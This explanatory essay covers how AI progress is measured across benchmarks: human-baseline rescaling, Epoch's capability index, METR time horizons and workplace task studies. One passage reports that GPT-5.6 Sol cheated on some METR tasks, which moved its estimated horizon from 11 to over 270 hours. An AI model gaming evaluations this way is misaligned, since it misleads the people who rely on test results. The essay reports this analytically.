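Yamashita needed only one series for his forecast because it concerned one game. Measuring how fast AI as a whole is advancing requires combining series with different units, such as Elo points, wrong words and missed faces, which can't be meaningfully averaged. Researchers have put different tests on a common scale in three main ways: by using the distance from a human score, a statistical estimate of each model's capability, or the time a task takes a person.

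### Distance from the human score

The simplest method rescales each test so that the first machine's score becomes −100 and the human score becomes 0:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − human score) / (human score − first score)

A score of −50 means a machine has closed half of the original gap, and a score above 0 means it has beaten the human baseline. The formula also works for error rates. Douwe Kiela and three colleagues used this scale for a chart in 2023. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) republishes their data, which cover twelve tests and the years 1998 to 2023.

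Apparent progress depends heavily on the choice of first score and human score. The table below shows three of the earlier ImageNet results, rescaled using different choices of both scores.

| First error | Human error | AlexNet, 2012 | GoogLeNet, 2014 | ResNet, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.2% (2010) | 5.1% | −49 | −7 | +7 |
| 16.4% (2012) | 5.1% | −100 | −14 | +14 |
| 28.2% (2010) | 12.0% | −27 | +33 | +52 |
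| 28.2% (2010) | 2.4% | −54 | −17 | −5 |

Every program's distance from the human line roughly doubles if the record starts in 2012 instead of 2010. ResNet is just above the line when the line is based on the first trained person's error rate, far above it when based on the second's, and below it when based on the "optimistic" human estimate.

The rescaling also hides the size of the original gap. A test starts at −100 whether the first machine was two points behind people or sixty. A small gap usually takes less time to close, so a test released when machines were already good tends to have a steep line. On GLUE, for example, machines passed non-expert humans within about a year. Steeper lines for newer tests may therefore mean faster progress, or only that the tests were easier for the machines available at the time.

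The choice of tests matters as much. Nine of the twelve are text-based, including questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and programming. Two use images and one uses speech, but none covers games, faces or forecasts. The list includes two versions of the same reading test, so an average of the lines would count reading twice.

Our World in Data also labels each test with the name of a whole field. "Handwriting recognition" is MNIST, which contains only single digits, and "speech recognition" is Switchboard. Microsoft's and IBM's systems made almost twice as many errors on CallHome, a harder set of telephone calls, as on Switchboard. A speech line above zero means a machine beat one group of transcribers on one kind of telephone call.

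### One scale for many tests

Because tests of language models saturate so quickly, no single one can cover a long period. Epoch's capability index connects old tests to new ones through models that took both. The statistical method comes from education, where examiners used it to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

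*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *α* is the test's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The formula gives the same S-shaped curve as the Elo formula, with a test in place of the opponent.

#### Two systems with no test in common

Suppose a system called Old took only test P, and a system called New took only test Q. A third system, Link, took both.

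| System | Test P | Test Q |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – |
| New | – | 50% |
| Link | 73% | 27% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, let both tests have a slope of 0.1 and set Link's capability at 130. Turning the formula round gives

*C* − *D* = ln(score / (1 − score)) / *α*

For Link on test P this is ln(0.73 / 0.27) / 0.1, or about 10, so P has a difficulty of 120. On test Q the result is about −10, so Q has a difficulty of 140. Old and New each scored 50 per cent, so their capabilities equal the difficulties of their tests, 120 and 140. New is 20 points ahead of Old, and the formula predicts that it would score 88 per cent on P.

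The comparison depends entirely on Link. If Link's training data had included some of Q's answers and Link had scored 50 per cent, Q's estimated difficulty would be 130, and New's estimated capability would also drop to 130. New's lead would halve, although neither New nor Old had changed.

Epoch's index has many such links. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it includes 41 tests, and a model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to get a rating. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives a range of plausible values for each. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the upward trend comes from the scores rather than from an assumption that newer models are better.

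Google DeepMind, whose models are on the list, funded the paper behind the index, and some of its researchers helped write it. Epoch runs the index independently.

#### The values so far

The numbers have no meaning on their own. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The table lists some of the record-setting models in Epoch AI's data as of the start of September 2026, shortly before GPT-6 Astra came out.

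| Released | Model | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | fixed |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

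GPT-4 stayed at the top for almost a year. The rate of 14 points a year dates from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first models that reason at length before answering. For models that don't reason this way, Epoch AI gives a rate of only 6 points a year. The order at the top is much less certain than the trend. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but the uncertainty interval for its score is more than six points wide, or nearly half a year of progress.

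A year's progress of 14 points raises scores more on some tests than on others. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Over 14 points centred on a test's difficulty, the expected score rises from 36 to 64 per cent on WeirdML and from 19 to 81 per cent on ARC-AGI. Journalists covering the same models would report a breakthrough if they looked only at ARC-AGI and steady improvement if they looked only at WeirdML.

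Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and describes the scale as linear, so in theory a ten-point gain is as impressive at 140 as at 100. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that, as with IQ, the size of the intervals depends on the modelling assumptions. This seems right, because a different S-shaped curve could give much the same ranking with different spacing, and progress that looks steady at 14 points a year might then appear to speed up or slow down. The ranking of models that are far apart is therefore more reliable than any claim about acceleration.

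The difficulty of the newest tests is also hard to estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the index probably overestimates it because few models have done well on them yet. Later results can change a model's index value even if nobody has retested the model.

The index leaves out some systems and may give misleading values for others. Test scores have to lie between 0 and 1, so Epoch excludes tests that give Elo ratings. A highly specialised model may get a low index value even if it is excellent at its own task. Developers can also tune models to well-known tests, and Epoch sees some evidence that the makers of freely downloadable models do this more than others. Separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber security restore some of the detail lost in a single number. For example, a model can have a mathematics value of 160 and a general value of 155.

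### Measuring tasks in human working time

An index point has no everyday meaning, but an hour of work does. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives models a large collection of tasks that people have also done. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR rates each task's difficulty by how long the human testers took. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which in simplified form is

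chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *β* determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon*, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Suppose a model has a horizon of five hours and *β* is 0.6. It would complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of five-hour tasks and 35 per cent of ten-hour tasks, so users couldn't rely on it to finish a five-hour job. The hours measure how long the tasks take people, and the model may need only minutes.

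According to Newsroom America, the horizon had been doubling about every four months. Epoch's index gives nearly the same rate. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon, so a rise of 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. Both rates are based on results from much the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

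#### Is every tenfold increase equally hard?

The curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a machine by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models by estimating from the data how difficulty for a machine changes with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but the assumption held fairly well elsewhere.

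Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A chart of horizons would show very fast progress while models were passing through the flat region. Fithian recommends publishing each horizon with diagnostic plots so readers can see where human time is a poor guide.

#### How the treatment of cheating changed one result

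In 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at anywhere from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. A modest difference in success rates can produce a range that wide if success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer.

For example, suppose *β* is 0.25 and a model passes 55 per cent of eight-hour tasks honestly and another 20 per cent by cheating. The formula gives a horizon of 14 hours if the tester counts cheating as failure, and 168 hours if the tester counts it as success, which raises the pass rate to 75 per cent. The 168-hour figure is also a long extrapolation if the collection contains few tasks of that length. A compiler should record the scoring rule and the longest tasks in the collection along with the horizon.

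#### Different horizons for different work

A model also has different horizons for different kinds of work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites METR's finding that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through web pages, were 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures. A model with a five-hour headline horizon might manage about three minutes of such work. But both horizons were doubling about twice a year, so visual computer use lagged by roughly three years.

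*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer tests of public models, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, the models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker at judgment than at coding, so no single time horizon can describe both.

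### Do the combined scores measure general ability?

A general model that does well on one test tends to do well on others, which is why a single capability value can summarise its results on dozens of tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also finds that the resulting ranking broadly matches users' experience. The index has kept rising as individual tests saturated and Epoch added harder ones, as one would expect if the models were gaining a broad ability and not just learning each test in turn.

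Correlation alone is weak evidence, though. Chess ratings and speech recognition both improved greatly between 1995 and 2004, so their yearly results would correlate strongly, even though no system could both play chess and recognize speech. Faster computers and more research helped both fields. Later language models are likewise better at most things than earlier ones, so their scores on different tasks would correlate even if the underlying skills were largely unrelated. Comparing models of the same age and cost would be more informative.

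Agreement between indices has a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* (April 2026) checks four metrics for an acceleration, including the capability index, METR's horizon and a combined mathematics score. The mathematics score is partly based on FrontierMath and a set of mock competition problems, which are also used in the capability index, so a rise in all three metrics does not amount to three independent confirmations. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the apparent acceleration in 2024 in both the index and the horizon might even come from the way people measure models, because they design tests in response to what current models can do.

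#### Can a developer buy skill?

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can get a system to almost any score on a known task. A score reached this way shows little about how the system would handle something new. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its existing knowledge.

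Much of the older record fits this argument, from speech recognisers that improved with more recordings to chess programs that can do nothing else.

The argument is harder to apply to recent general models, because they have also improved quickly on tests meant to resist this kind of preparation. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored about 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, with the same harness. Developers can still train a model on many similar games, so the gain may not all come from a better ability to learn. In July 2026, Epoch AI released a test in which models played a complex board game and had the chance to improve with experience. The first results suggested that they struggled to do so, but those results predate Astra and don't settle how well the newest models learn.

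#### What changed when one model took all the tests

Brundage made a related objection when most AI systems were still narrow. In a passage that Constantin quotes in her 2017 essay, he described progress as mainly towards "general approaches for building narrow systems". The methods behind AlphaGo were useful for many problems, but each use produced a separate program. Constantin agreed, and could find no estimates of how well systems were learning to transfer skills from one field to another.

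She also found that deep learning, although a general method, had not helped equally in every field, a difference that an average across fields would have hidden. It had raised performance in image and speech recognition above earlier trends, but had not clearly done so in language tasks or strategy games.

Brundage's description no longer fits the leading general models. A broad index of their scores is much more meaningful than an average of the scores of the best chess engine and the best speech recogniser would have been in 2005. The range of tasks these models can do is also some evidence of transfer between tasks, because nobody trains a model separately for every question it can answer.

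But a single model can still take only the tests that somebody has built, and most of those have answers that a computer can check. Grace's warning about easily measured tasks applies to these tests too, and there is a second reason to expect language models to improve quickly on them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can judge success, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success may be unclear for years. Tasks that are easy to measure are therefore also easier to train for, so an index of them may rise faster than ability in general.

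Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's review of Anthropic's internal data, in which the company's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at close to twice the earlier rate. It warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and might overstate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check the analysis, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

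In a rough comparison using Epoch's public values, the best score among Anthropic models rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by 22.4 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. But no Anthropic model had beaten Fable 5 by the start of September, and counting those extra months lowers the later rate to 16.8 points a year, only 1.3 times the earlier one. The public data therefore also show an acceleration, as METR found, but its size depends on whether the calculation ends on the day of a record or a few months later.

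### Comparing test scores with work

The tasks in AI tests don't correspond directly to the tasks in jobs. *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) links 59 kinds of work task to 328 AI tests through 14 mental abilities, such as planning and processing images. Few jobs require playing Go, for example, but playing it well takes some ability to plan, which many jobs also require.

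Another team had used the trends in Eckersley and Nasser's notebook for a similar purpose, but Tolan and colleagues decided against this because performance jumps at different points on different tests, which makes the trends hard to compare. They instead measured research activity, which shows where people are working but not how much progress they have made. They found that some very actively researched abilities, including visual and auditory processing, mattered for tasks that took up comparatively little working time in advanced economies. Much progress in recognising faces or speech could therefore have a limited effect on work as a whole. The study covers AI research from before today's general models, so its ranking of abilities may no longer hold.

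#### Thousands of tasks, judged by workers

A more direct approach is to give models real work tasks and ask people in those jobs to judge the results. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did this with more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. Experienced workers made over 60,000 judgements of whether an answer was good enough to use without edits.

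The researchers wanted to know whether AI suddenly masters a narrow group of tasks, like a crashing wave, or improves gradually on many at once, like a rising tide. They found little evidence of crashing waves. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the share of minimally sufficient answers rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Murray reports in *How will AI automation hit* that the failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

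This supports the view that general models improve broadly. It also differs sharply from METR's results. When a task was ten times as long, the success rate in the MIT study fell by only six or seven percentage points. If success continued to decline at the same rate from 70 per cent at an hour and a half, it would not reach 50 per cent until tasks took well over 1,000 hours. That figure is not credible, because it extrapolates far beyond ordinary text tasks, but it shows why a time horizon is a poor summary when length hardly affects success.

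Long tasks are probably hard for different reasons in the two sets. The MIT researchers gave the models all the information they needed and asked for text. A long software task may instead require many steps that each depend on the last. The MIT researchers also set a low standard, since an answer only had to be minimally sufficient.

Results also varied by occupation, from below 50 per cent for legal tasks to over 70 per cent for text tasks in installation, maintenance and repair. The study covered only the written part of the work, so the second figure doesn't measure whether a language model can do physical repairs.

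Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97 per cent on most text-based tasks by 2030 if recent trends continue. Murray notes that they regard this projection as an upper bound. Even a 90 per cent success rate would leave a lot of checking to do. If a piece of work consists of ten tasks, each with that success rate, and failures are independent, all ten would succeed only 35 per cent of the time.

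#### Matching experts without replacing them

OpenAI's GDPval comes closer to professional work because its tasks, which hundreds of experts helped build, are drawn from real jobs across the US economy. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark's release. Yet in February 2026, Epoch AI still described AI's economic effects as muted.

According to Epoch, a test has to run quickly and repeatedly, which favours tidy tasks with a clear end. Real work involves vague instructions, missing context and several pieces of software. An Epoch employee tested AI systems on three tasks from their own job.

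| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model | It worked, but many of its predictions were wrong and some features were missing |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | After about forty comments in two rounds, rewriting it from scratch still seemed easier |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | One system copied the main text to one site but invented the footnotes |

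The third task was mostly tedious copying and took a person about two hours. The systems failed at it, although two hours was well within the headline horizons of the time. Their failure is consistent with the much shorter horizons for visual computer use. One person ran the trial and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task, so a more patient user might have done better. The systems are now out of date, though newer ones also fell short in Epoch's November trial.

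A job can also change as machines take over parts of it. If a model writes better interview questions than a podcast host does, the host can spend more time following up on the answers. Success on a job's current tasks therefore doesn't show when a machine could replace the person who does them. Slow adoption can delay economic effects, so muted effects in early 2026 don't prove that the models lacked the ability.

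In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes the stronger claim that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do, and that the gap is growing. He bases this on figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use by their own staff. On his reading, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time in actual use grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

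Such data are valuable because the tasks come from ordinary work rather than from a test designer. They are less suitable for measuring a trend, because nobody holds the tasks constant. As the systems improve, employees will probably give them harder and vaguer work, so the success rate on tasks of a given length could stay flat despite the improvement.
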